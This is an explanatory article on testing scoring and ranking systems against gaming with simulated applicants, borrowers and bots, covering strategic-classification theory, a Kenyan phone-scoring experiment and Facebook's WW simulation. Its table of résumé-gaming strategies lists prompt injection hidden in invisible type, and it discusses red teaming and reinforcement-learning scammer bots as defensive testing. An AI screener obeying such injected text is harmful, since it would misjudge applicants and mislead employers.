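# Testing AI evaluators with simulated applicants, students and sellers before deployment

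## What it means to game an evaluator, and how a simulation can test for it

Many organisations now use software to make the first judgement about people. Employers use it to rank résumés, schools to grade written answers, and lenders to score borrowers. Shoppers also use it to choose between products. An evaluator is any system that scores, ranks, grades or selects people or their products, with consequences for those people. People whose prospects depend on an evaluator learn how it works and adapt to it. Some researchers and companies therefore test evaluators on a simulated population before real users arrive. The population is a set of artificial agents, with different traits and aims, that stand in for the applicants, students or sellers the evaluator will judge.

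Suppose a résumé screener adds points for each relevant skill an applicant lists. The rule works well enough on past résumés, because people who listed more skills usually had more. Then applicants learn about the points. One spends three months learning a database language and adds it to her résumé, another adds it without learning it, and both scores go up by the same amount.

Just adding the line is gaming, because it changes the evaluator's input but not the quality that the employer wants to measure. An applicant who takes the course improves that quality and so deserves the higher score.

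### Gaming and improvement

People can game an evaluator without lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a model trained on past pupils would put weight on it. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The books are real and the parents have broken no rule, but the count no longer carries much information about the child. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Ecosystem*, a draft textbook chapter on AI benchmarks from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes gaming as making a signal that is easy to produce imitate one that is hard to produce.

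Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the rule secret prevents gaming for long, since outsiders can work out much of it from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, share the doubt and add that secrecy favours insiders. They also reject a rule whose decisions nobody can influence, because it gives nobody a reason to improve.

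Their own model shows when an evaluator can reward the right kind of effort. A teacher sees each student's test score and homework score and decides how much each counts towards the grade. The student has a fixed amount of effort to spend on studying, which raises both scores, or on cheating on the test or looking up homework answers, which each raise only one. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of studying adds 1 point to each score, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5 points to one score. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 1.5 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 1, so the student cheats. If both scores count equally, an hour of cheating or copying adds only 0.75 and an hour of studying still adds 1, so the student studies.

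Now suppose cheating and copying each add 3 points an hour. Half an hour of each adds 1.5 points to both scores, more than an hour of studying does, so no choice of weights can make studying the better option. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this sort of trade is the only real obstacle, at least among rules that never lower a student's grade for a higher score on any feature. When students can't gain by swapping honest effort for dishonest effort, a weighted sum is enough to bring about the effort the teacher wants.

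### The strategic classification model

Strategic classification is the theory of decision rules when the people being evaluated change their features, at some effort or expense, to get a better decision. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between Jury, the evaluator, and Contestant, who represents the people being evaluated.

1. Jury publishes a rule f, which assigns a result to every possible set of features.
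2. A person with features x looks at f and considers moving to some other features z. The move costs c(x,z).
3. The person picks the z that maximises f(z) − c(x,z), the result minus the cost of getting there. This is the best response. Staying put costs nothing.
4. Jury applies f to the new features, but her success depends on the old ones: she wants to accept the people who deserved it before anyone moved.

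In the original paper, f is either −1 (reject) or +1 (accept), so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, and people change their features only if doing so costs less than 2. If a book costs 0.04 on that scale, a family will buy up to 49 books to get its child into the school, but not 50. A school that sets its cutoff at 100 books therefore admits everyone who started with 51 or more. If 100 is the right cutoff, the school should announce 149. Families with 100 books will then buy the 49 they need, while families with 99 won't buy any because they would need 50.

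For costs of this simple type, Hardt and colleagues' learning algorithm essentially finds the best cut-off from labelled examples, allowing for how much people are willing to change to pass it. They tried it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when their assumed costs were quite inaccurate and there was little gaming. The adjusted cut-off puts a burden on honest people, since a family that owned 120 books all along now has to buy 29 more.

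The model makes strong assumptions. People know the rule exactly and calculate perfectly, and Jury knows their costs. The model also doesn't allow for real improvement, because Jury counts only the original features, so every change people make is gaming by definition. Later versions do allow for improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose the résumé screener's score gives a weight of 0.5 each to a genuine feature, such as the result of a supervised skills test, and a cosmetic one, such as the number of skill keywords. One unit of effort raises the genuine feature by 0.5 and the cosmetic one by 2. These rates come from *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025), which compared the theory with advice from large language models (LLMs). In its loan setting, monthly income has the rate 0.5 and the number of open credit lines has the rate 2. Effort e on either feature has a cost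 of e²/2, which rises faster as effort increases.

The applicant chooses how much effort to put into each feature:

- Genuine: the payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 × e − e²/2, which peaks at e = 0.25. The score rises by 0.0625.
- Cosmetic: the payoff is 0.5 × 2 × e − e²/2, which peaks at e = 1. The score rises by 1.0.

The total gain is 1.0625, and about 94% of it comes from gaming. The applicant has no built-in preference for cheating. She makes some real improvements, and she would make more if they were better rewarded.

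That figure is so high for a feature only four times as easy to move because ease counts twice. An easier feature attracts more effort, and each unit of that effort moves it further. With equal weights, a fourfold advantage in ease becomes a sixteenfold difference in gain. Shifting weight to the genuine feature reduces the gain from gaming. At 0.8 for the genuine feature and 0.2 for the cosmetic one, the two gains are equal, at 0.16 each. At 0.9 and 0.1, gaming makes up about 16% of the total gain. But keywords did carry some information about applicants who weren't gaming, and the employer loses more of it as their weight falls.

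The example has no cut-off, but most real decisions do, and this matters for a simulation. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) works out how people best respond to a threshold when manipulation takes less effort than improvement but may fail, while improvement is certain to work. People close to the threshold manipulate. People further away may improve, if the effort is small enough, or do nothing. The amount of gaming therefore depends on how many applicants are near the threshold, which is a property of the population and not of the evaluator.

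The other complication is that people may face an evaluator many times. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models this case, assuming that each unit of improvement takes a fixed amount of effort and each unit of gaming takes less. In a single encounter, no rule can make people improve. Over many encounters, a real skill keeps helping, so the effective effort of improving falls to (1 − βγ) times the original, where β is how much people care about the future and γ is how well the skill lasts, both below 1. If both are 0.9, the factor is 0.19, and improvement can compete with gaming even if it takes five times as much effort. The evaluator still needs a suitable rule, but one may exist. A simulation that gives each agent a single attempt would miss this and would probably overstate gaming.

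### Retraining

An operator who notices padded résumés will usually retrain the screener on recent data. Applicants then respond to the new version, and the operator retrains again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines whether this cycle ever stabilizes. A prediction is "performative" if it changes the thing it predicts.

In the simplest example, repeated retraining never settles on a prediction. A model has to predict one number, and the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is one half or more and 1 whenever it is less. Each retraining fits the latest outcome perfectly, which causes the opposite outcome next time, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

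Their main theorem uses ε, a measure of how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. If ε is small relative to the curvature of the training objective, retraining converges quickly to a stable point, a model that is already the best fit to the data it brings about. If ε is too large, retraining may not converge. Perdomo and colleagues illustrated this with 18,357 real borrower records and simulated reactions, in which borrowers could change three of ten features: the number of open credit lines, the share of available credit in use, and the number of real-estate loans. The scoring model settled within a few rounds when reactions were weak and diverged when they were strong. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar credit simulation and interprets the stable model as one that has learned to rely less on the features people can manipulate.

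Reactions are not always weak, so that result offers limited comfort. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) estimated the costs of gaming from the behaviour of phone users in Kenya. In its simulations, periodic retraining could perform poorly and converge slowly or not at all.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) has since shown that retraining can converge even when reactions to predictions are strong. On a video platform that predicts watch time, for example, watch time depends partly on a video's quality, which is stable, and partly on the prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. If the stable part is 1 and the feedback is twice the current prediction, plain retraining from zero gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing. With a penalty on large predictions (regularisation) strong enough to divide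 each result by 3, the sequence becomes 0.33, 0.56, 0.70 and approaches 1. Across many videos, the predictions converge to a fixed multiple of quality, however strong the feedback, provided the penalty is large enough. It is less clear how far this applies to gaming. The proof requires the average outcome, for given features, to be a stable part plus a part proportional to the prediction, and padding changes what a listed skill means in ways that may not fit that form.

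These models track the evaluator, while *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) also tracks the people being evaluated. It simulates moderate and strict lenders alongside good and bad borrowers, and a strategy spreads whenever it earns more than its group's average. A loan is worth 50 to a borrower, improving costs 5 and faking costs 1. When the simulation starts from an even mix, every lender ends up strict, every bad borrower fakes, and every good borrower pays to look better than should be necessary. Improvement dies out because, in this version, moderate lenders accept both improvers and fakers and strict lenders reject both, so improving gains nothing over faking.

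The outcome changes when strict lenders tell rejected applicants what to improve and then accept those who do. All the bad borrowers eventually improve from many starting points, but from others the system cycles: lenders relax, borrowers start faking, lenders tighten, borrowers improve, and lenders relax again. Couto and colleagues also found that faster retraining can lead to a worse state, in which gaming by unqualified borrowers prevails. An operator who plans to rely on frequent updates might want to simulate their effects first.

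### Building a simulated population

When people differ in many ways and influence one another, equations get unwieldy, and the usual tool is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many agents follow their own rules and the overall pattern emerges from what they do. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a test bed. Agents from two groups live on a grid. Each agent stays where it is if enough of its neighbours belong to its own group and otherwise moves to a random empty cell. Even a modest preference for neighbours from the same group can sort the whole grid into separate clusters without any rule about clustering.

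To test an evaluator, the modeller replaces the grid with rounds of submissions. In each round, agents of several kinds choose what to submit, the evaluator scores it, and the agents see part of the result before choosing again.

Fixed-rule agents are the oldest kind of simulated agent. The modeller supplies their features, their costs, what they know about the score, and a formula for choosing what to do, such as the best response. Anyone can inspect every step, and thousands of runs take little computing. But these agents use only strategies the modeller has already thought of, so an agent built to change two features will never try changing a third.

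Reinforcement-learning agents need no formula, only a list of actions and a reward, such as 1 for each acceptance. Over many rounds, they shift towards the actions that earned rewards. They can find combinations that nobody planned, but only from the listed actions, and they may need far more attempts than any job applicant makes. Learners also make mistakes, which changes the behaviour the evaluator faces. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models agents who choose the wrong manipulation more often when the best and the next best are close in value. It also notes a technical problem with measuring learning, because the standard measures assume a fixed set of manipulations while the available ones differ from one applicant to the next.

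An LLM agent is a large language model with a role, a goal, a set of actions and often a memory. It has already learned roughly what a résumé or a sales pitch looks like, so it can generate strategies in plain language, including some that the modeller never listed. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which uses LLMs as bank depositors, compares this approach with the AI Economist, a line of work that trains its agents by reinforcement learning. An off-the-shelf LLM needs no such training, but the modeller has to do more to check that its behaviour is sensible and that small changes to the set-up don't overturn the result.

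In a clean check, Blando and colleagues had an LLM count neighbours for one agent in Schelling's model and changed nothing else. Small models failed at simple classification or called the wrong functions. Larger models passed, and the share of contented agents then evolved just as in the original, though the simulation took much longer to run. The test works because the right answer is already known, whereas nobody knows in advance how a thousand job applicants will behave.

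Whatever kind of agent is used, the modeller must also decide what it can see. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) are particularly careful about this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, where the evaluators are benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, and the parties under evaluation are AI companies. LLMs play the companies' strategy teams, a regulator and the funders, while fixed rules handle the scoring and 51 groups of consumers. Every agent can see scores and market shares, but only the company itself can see its plans. No agent can see the models' true capabilities or the benchmarks' true weights, so the companies have to infer from their scores what a benchmark rewards.

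Dave and colleagues used the simulation to test whether keeping test questions private brings benchmark scores closer to user satisfaction. With LLM planners, the gap between the two shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on three. They then repeated the experiment with fixed-rule planners, using 50 runs per condition instead of 10, and the direction of the change matched on 12 of the 13. This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the LLM, but as they point out, it doesn't test the scoring rules, which both versions share. They call the simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor", which seems right because its consumers and benchmark weights are based partly on their own judgement.

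A simulation needs outside data to become a predictor, because two runs can agree with each other and both be wrong about how people behave. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) describes validation as asking whether the model accurately represents the real system, and recommends comparing its results with independent data and with existing models. For simulated applicants or sellers, the relevant standard is behavioural fidelity, which is how closely their choices match human ones in the average, the spread and the change over time.

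### Exploit discovery, prevalence and adaptation

How much fidelity a simulation needs depends on what its operator wants to know, and there are three separate questions.

- Exploit discovery: does a particular way of gaming work?
- Prevalence: what share of real people will use it?
- Adaptation: how will behaviour change over repeated contact with the evaluator?

People tend to confuse the first two because both seem to measure how bad the gaming will be. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, looks for the largest gain that any strategy yields. If g(s) is the gain from strategy s, this is the maximum of g(s) over all strategies. Automated red teaming uses software to do that search. An estimate for the population multiplies the gain from each strategy by the share of people who use it, p(s), and adds up the results, which gives the sum of p(s) × g(s).

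Invented figures for the résumé screener illustrate how much the two can differ. Prompt injection, in the first row, means placing text in a document to influence an AI system that reads it.

| Strategy | Gain in points | Share at launch | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in invisible type | 40 | 1% | 20% |
| Listing skills the applicant lacks | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Copying phrases from the job advert | 4 | 50% | 40% |
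| No gaming | 0 | 19% | 10% |

The red team reports that prompt injection inflates a score by 40 points, both at launch and a year later. At launch, the average inflation across applicants is 5.4 points, and prompt injection accounts for only 0.4 of them, so an employer who cared about the typical shortlist would deal with false skills first. A year later, the exploit is unchanged but more people use it, so the average is 12.6 points and prompt injection accounts for 8 of them.

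The questions also differ in the evidence they require. Finding exploits requires no human data. If a simulated applicant finds a line of text that raises any résumé's score by 40 points, the operator can check this by adding the line to résumés and submitting them to the screener. It doesn't matter whether the agent that found the line resembles a human. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since a better searcher might have found an exploit. Experiments are needed to determine how automated testers compare with human ones.

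To estimate how common gaming will be, a simulation needs applicants who resemble real ones. The textbook best response is a poor guide to this. In the worked example, every applicant with the same costs makes the same effort, whatever their starting features, so the predicted share of gamers is 100%. Real applicants differ in what they know, what they can afford and what they are willing to do. The modeller needs evidence for the share who will game, because if that share is simply assumed, the simulation's result will only repeat the assumption.

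Measuring adaptation requires the same data at several points in time, along with a record of what the evaluator did in between. In Couto and colleagues' model, the behavior of lenders and borrowers moves in cycles. Faking rises while lenders are relaxed and falls after they tighten, even though the people and the costs stay the same, so a single survey would show only one of these trends.

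## Phone users in Kenya who were paid to fool a scoring rule

A modeller can measure the costs of gaming a rule, instead of assuming them, by offering people money to game it and recording what they do. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They first described the experiment in a 2020 paper and revised some of the estimates in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), which the *American Economic Review* lists among its forthcoming articles.

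The experiment imitated digital credit. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans over the phone and score applicants on how they use it, such as whom they call and how often. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding, so many people had reason to wonder what raises the score. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use and paid people according to some of them. The average weekly payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan at the time, about $4.80.

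### Paying people to change one habit at a time

The Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, recruited the participants and helped them install the app. Each participant received a new "challenge" every Wednesday. It ran until the following Tuesday, and the money arrived by mobile transfer a day later.

For the first 19 weeks, the challenges were simple. Each week, about a third of the participants got a flat payment and had nothing to do, which showed how they used their phones without incentives. The others were offered a rate for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers drew both the behaviour and the rate at random, and a few rates were negative, so each call or text cost the participant money. Because the rates were random, the difference in calls between people on high and low rates measures the effect of the money.

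Reversing the best-response calculation from the résumé example turns those responses into costs. If making d more calls a week than usual costs c × d²/2 cents, and each call earns β cents, the best response is d = β/c extra calls. So if an offer of 2 cents a call produces 4 extra calls, c is 0.5. A larger c means the behaviour is harder to fake.

Björkegren and colleagues estimated c for more than 60 behaviours. The last column below gives a typical person's calculated weekly response to an offer of 1 cent per unit.

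| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra units a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Texts sent on the busiest day for sending | 1.68 | 0.6 |
| Texts received on the busiest day for receiving | 3.47 | 0.3 |

Texts are much easier to change than calls, which cost more. Outgoing calls are easier to change than incoming ones, because an incoming call depends on someone else ringing. Sent and received texts are almost equally easy to change, presumably because a text asking for a reply usually gets one. Simple totals are also easier to change than complicated measures of the same activity, such as the count on the busiest day or the variation from day to day.

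The ranking of costs is more trustworthy than the individual numbers. In the raw data, an extra cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16, so the true figure could be far from 25. Costs at the other end of the list, for behaviours such as average call length, run into the millions and billions. They are in different units, and the estimation method pushes weak responses towards zero, so it is safest to read them as showing no measurable response. The assumption that costs are quadratic held up fairly well. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, found that behaviour moved roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, though people seemed to react less to deductions than to rewards.

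The ability to game the rule also varied from person to person. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9% easier on average, but most of the variation was unrelated to this or anything else the researchers had recorded.

### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it will cause

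A standard scoring rule uses a person's natural behaviour x to predict the payment or loan y that they ought to get. The prediction is α + βx, where α and β minimise the average of (y − α − βx)².

With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and the costs form a matrix C. Once the rule is in use, behaviour moves from x to x + C⁻¹β, the many-variable version of adding β/c. The strategy-robust estimator fits the rule to this shifted behaviour by minimising the average of (y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))². The weights appear in this formula both as the reward for each behaviour and as the cause of the gaming, so the fit accounts for the extra gaming that raising a weight would cause.

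In principle, C also records whether changing one behaviour makes another easier. For example, offering to pay people for missed incoming calls raised the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they were asking friends to ring them. Björkegren and colleagues set nearly all of these cross-effects to zero because they were too noisy to use.

A made-up case with four people shows how the estimator works. Two of them naturally make 10 calls a week and deserve 10 cents, and two make 20 and deserve 20. In each pair, one person can't change their number of calls, and the other has a c of 0.1 and so makes 10β extra calls when the rule pays β cents a call. The standard rule pays 1 cent a call, which fits the natural behaviour perfectly. The robust rule is calculated using the fact that half the people can game it, but without identifying which half, and pays 0.59 cents a call plus a flat 4.4 cents.

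| Deserved payment | Can add calls? | Paid by the standard rule | Paid by the robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10 | 10.3 |
| 10 | Yes | 20 | 13.8 |
| 20 | No | 20 | 16.2 |
| 20 | Yes | 30 | 19.7 |

Under the standard rule, the light caller who games it gets as much as the heavy caller who doesn't. The robust rule ranks the four callers correctly and cuts the typical error (the root mean squared error) from 7.1 cents to 2.7. If nobody gamed the rules, the robust rule would be less accurate than the standard one because it pays too little per call.

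Gaming does damage because some people can add calls more easily than others. If all four could add calls equally easily, each would add 10 under the standard rule, and the operator could subtract 10 cents from everyone. When only some of them can, a high count becomes ambiguous. It also matters who finds gaming easier. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, it was the people who deserved more. Gaming then made the predictions more accurate, and the robust rule put more weight on the behaviour that people could fake than it did when deserving people found gaming harder.

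Retraining on gamed data only partly corrects the rule, because each round treats the latest behaviour as fixed. In the four-person case, the weight on calls would go from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settle at about 0.68 rather than at the best weight, with a typical error of 2.8 cents. Björkegren and colleagues simulated the same process with the costs they had measured in Kenya. Retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For one target, it ended up less accurate than a rule that had never been retrained.

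### Paying people to look rich or clever

In the second stage, from November 2019 to January 2020, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as high earners based on their phone use. Other challenges rewarded them for looking "intelligent" (scoring above the median on a non-verbal reasoning test), married, or good with technology, among other things. Ideally, payment would depend only on the person's actual trait, so in the intelligence challenge everyone above the median would get 1,000 shillings and everyone else nothing, however they used their phones that week. Changing the behaviours in the rules could not make a person richer or cleverer within a week, so any such change was gaming.

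Participants were randomly assigned a standard or a robust rule. The standard rule was fitted with LASSO, a common form of regression that drops weak predictors. Each rule used at most three behaviours so people could read it on a small screen. The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call and deducted 0.11 cents per text sent. Instead of paying for texts received, it made a deduction for evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

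The experiment also randomized how much participants knew about the scoring rule. In half of the design, they were told only the target and the maximum reward. In the other half, they saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that calculated the payment for any number of calls and texts.

People who didn't know the formula were bad at guessing it. Across all the rules, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that earned money, which is below the 50% expected by chance. When people could see the formula, the figure was 75.4%. In the income challenge, people facing the secret rule sent more texts on average even though the rule deducted money for texts, but that estimate is noisy. Secrecy therefore protected the rules for a week, which is compatible with Hardt and colleagues' doubt that it does so for long.

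Björkegren and colleagues measured a rule's accuracy by the typical gap between what it paid and what the person deserved:

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the rule and switching to the robust version at the same time would raise the error by only 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. The 2020 paper had put this increase at about 8%. Compared with keeping the robust rule secret, disclosing it raised the error by 11%. In each of these comparisons, disclosure still increased the error, but by less than half as much as it did under the standard rule.

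The 51-cent difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant when all the challenges are pooled (p = 0.021). It is far from significant for income alone (p = 0.495), because fewer than 100 people faced each disclosed income rule. The pooled result also holds when the comparison excludes people who were paid in the first stage to change the same behaviours, so it doesn't seem to depend on practice.

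There are two reasons not to apply the 23% to a real lender. Björkegren and colleagues chose targets partly because the standard and robust rules differed on them, which they acknowledge favours rules that are easier to game. Phone use was also a weak predictor, and a lender with a better model could lose more accuracy to gaming. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so paying everybody the same amount would have raised the error for those two targets by little more than 1%.

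### How well the fitted model predicted the gaming

After measuring the costs, Björkegren and colleagues could simulate how participants would respond to any linear rule before using it. This simulated population was built from about the best data one could hope for, because the costs came from the same pool of people, on the same phones, a few weeks earlier.

The simulation was very accurate for robust rules. It predicted that disclosure would raise the error by 9.8%, and the experiment found 9.3%. For standard rules, it predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. The predicted increase in error was nearly five times the real one.

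The model was better at ranking rules. It was a good guide to which disclosed rules would do well or badly, much better than the usual assumption that behaviour stays the same. But this depended on including unexplained differences between people. When the researchers removed these, so that simulated participants differed only according to their technical skills, the model ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as if it had ignored gaming. The researchers chose how much unexplained variation to include partly by judgement. They set a value before the second stage, checked its fit as results came in, and kept it for all but one week.

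Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, and that it may not need precise costs to do so. The results are encouraging for using simulations to choose between evaluators, but much less so for using them to predict how bad the gaming will be. Even a model fitted to real people got that badly wrong for the rules that were easiest to game.

### What a paid trial measures and what it misses

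Simulated agents don't buy airtime or ask friends for help, so the modeller has to decide how hard it is for them to game a rule. The Kenyan participants spent money and time and asked for favours to do it. They also varied in ways that the background questions had not captured, and this variation turned out to matter most for the simulation. A similar pilot can run before an evaluator is deployed. It needs to cover only one behaviour at a time, because the model can then combine the results to simulate any rule of the same form.

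The experiment gives almost no information about how people adapt to a scoring rule over time. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the next one was usually different. The researchers also never gave participants a secret rule for a target after showing them the formula for the same target. This kept knowledge of the formula from skewing the comparison, but it ruled out the kind of learning that would worry a lender. Participants also had little reason to swap tips, since a friend in the study would probably have had a different challenge that week.

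Real borrowers have more time and help than the experiment's participants, who were ordinary people with six days and payments capped at $10. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who worked out a lender's algorithm by studying its approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. In their 2020 paper, they report that a quick web search suggested more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score". The experiment had no equivalent of the professional fraudster or the advice industry.

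The low stakes are realistic for a small phone loan. For a job or a mortgage, though, an applicant might find it worth buying a second phone or writing a program to send the texts, and after that each extra text costs almost nothing. The study measured costs at a few cents per text, so it can't show how high the stakes must be for that to happen. It also has an opposite bias, towards more manipulation, because it openly invited people to change their behaviour for money. A loan applicant might hold back out of honesty or fear of being caught, but participants in Nairobi had neither reason to.

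Pilots are slow and expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, 13 of them experts and the rest online workers, to guess how far a typical Kenyan participant would change a behaviour for a given payment. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet when the researchers used the guesses to build a robust rule for income and simulated its disclosure, the rule achieved about four-fifths of the improvement gained by using the measured costs. A rule for intelligence built the same way achieved none of the improvement, though there was very little to gain.

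One online worker's comment may be as useful as the numbers. The worker wrote that if calls cost 4 cents a minute and the study pays 2 cents a second, the thing to do is call a friend and leave both phones connected all day. The quadratic model can't represent that plan because it assumes each extra minute is harder than the last, while the tenth hour of this call is as easy and profitable as the first.

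## Facebook's simulated bad actors on its own platform code

Software could find a plan like the all-day phone call by trial and error if it can act on the real system and its list of actions includes long calls. In 2020 Facebook described such a system, called WW because it is a smaller version of the World Wide Web. WW runs bots on Facebook's code and rewards some of them for breaking the platform's rules. It predates the use of LLM agents for this purpose, so its bots follow fixed rules, imitate recorded behaviour or learn by reinforcement.

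Facebook acts as an evaluator when it decides which posts to delete and which accounts to block. A scammer who makes a fake account look ordinary is gaming that evaluator, and Facebook wanted to find such tricks before real scammers did.

### Test users, real code and an adjustable layer

*WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) introduced WW and the general method behind it, web-enabled simulation. Unlike an ordinary agent-based model, which simulates people and their surroundings, a web-enabled simulation models only the people and runs them on the platform's actual software, which at Facebook is hundreds of millions of lines of code.

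Each bot is a test user, an account with no real person behind it. The bots call Facebook's internal code libraries directly instead of clicking through the website or the app. A message between two bots passes through the same back-end systems as a message between two people.

Privacy constraints keep the bots away from real users. Facebook also has to keep the bots' activity out of its business statistics and stop them from crashing the live site by using too much computing power. Bots that can only observe may be able to read real data, because they can't change anything, but bots that post or send messages need an artificial social network.

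Each bot interacts with the platform through an adjustable layer that Ahlgren and colleagues call the mechanism, which controls what the bot can do and see. Engineers can use it to limit how many messages a bot sends, hide information from the bot, or give it a feature that Facebook hasn't released. To test a new privacy restriction, engineers would normally have to change the platform's code and rebuild it, which can take hours. With WW, they can impose the restriction on the bots without changing the code.

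### A scammer, its targets and a search for obstacles

The scam simulation needs only two bots. The scammer learns by reinforcement, and its reward depends on how well it finds suitable targets. The target follows fixed rules that the engineers wrote to imitate a likely victim.

A search program looks for mechanism settings that make the scammer bot less successful. Each scammer bot carries its own settings, so many copies can try different ones in parallel, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of luck. Ahlgren and colleagues call this automated mechanism design. *Facebook builds bots so it can watch how they harass each other* (Smith, 2020) reports that Mark Harman, the Facebook researcher who presented WW to the press, compared the settings to speed bumps.

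The search also has to avoid inconveniencing ordinary users, or it would block every message. Suppose the setting is a daily cap on friend requests. The figures below are invented.

| Daily cap | Targets found | Targets found after the scammer relearns | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 15% |

A cap of 20 requests initially cuts the scammer's success by 60% and blocks hardly any ordinary requests. The scammer then learns to choose its 20 requests more carefully, perhaps by targeting friends of people who have already accepted, and the reduction shrinks to 20%. An engineer who tested the cap only on the original scammer would greatly overestimate the cap's effect.

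A setting can work well without identifying scammers, for example by hiding likely victims from them. Björkegren and colleagues' robust scoring rule had a similar advantage.

Ahlgren and colleagues withhold the details of their scam countermeasures because scammers could use them. They also give no results for the search, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

They also describe other adversaries, such as bots that try to see another bot's private photos and bots that collect as much data as they can. Facebook (2020) also mentioned bots that try to buy guns or drugs in a post announcing the project.

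### Platform realism and end-user realism

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of realism in a simulation. Platform realism is the extent to which it uses the real platform, and end-user realism is how closely its bots behave like real users. Web-enabled simulation has platform realism by design. They argue that end-user realism is often desirable but not always necessary. For instance, there is no real behaviour to copy for a feature that nobody has used yet.

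Ahlgren and colleagues' clearest example is Messenger, Facebook's chat service. Bots that regularly messaged one another were enough to detect some faults that show up as a drop in total messages. Conventional tests can miss such faults because they usually follow one user at a time. The researchers call these faults "social bugs" and the use of interacting bots to find them "social testing".

In Ahlgren and colleagues' analysis, as much as 25% of the most impactful bugs on the live platform were social, and at least 10% of those suited automated checks. That makes about 2.5% of the most impactful bugs. This is an estimate of what the method could catch, and they don't say how many bugs they analysed or how many WW had found.

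The Messenger bots didn't need to write sensible messages because the fault was in the software. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London who was not involved, made a similar point in VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built to bug-test its platform* (2020). He thought letting bots roam a copy of the network and press buttons was a great way to find bugs, and noted that testers had done this for years.

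#### Discovery

Bots don't need to resemble people to find exploits that depend only on the platform, such as a way to open another bot's private photos. But a scam also depends on how the victim responds. If the rule-based targets trust strangers more readily than people do, the scammer bot may learn a trick that works only on bots. If they are too suspicious, it may abandon a trick that would work on people. Ahlgren and colleagues accept that, to prevent harm between users, the bad actors must be "reasonably faithful" and the bots that play normal users must faithfully copy people's responses.

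Replacing the rule-based targets with LLMs wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that LLM agents often applied security advice more strictly than real users do. In one test, real people disclosed more about themselves when they had explicit control over their information, while some of the simulated users disclosed less. Overcautious simulated victims could make a platform look safer than it is.

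#### Prevalence

WW can't show how common a scam will be, because the engineers decide how many scammers there are. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) explains how Meta, Facebook's parent company, sets up its simulated populations. In one example, 10% of the test users often list goods on Marketplace, Facebook's buying and selling service, and the other 90% mostly do other things. That split is fine for testing Marketplace, but the engineers chose the 10%.

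The scammer bot's reward for finding targets also leaves out the risk of prosecution and the money available from honest work, which a real person would weigh. Harman told VentureBeat that the bots only need the "high-level statistical properties" of real users. Even if the bots had those properties, matching users' current behaviour wouldn't establish how many people would start scamming after a change to the platform.

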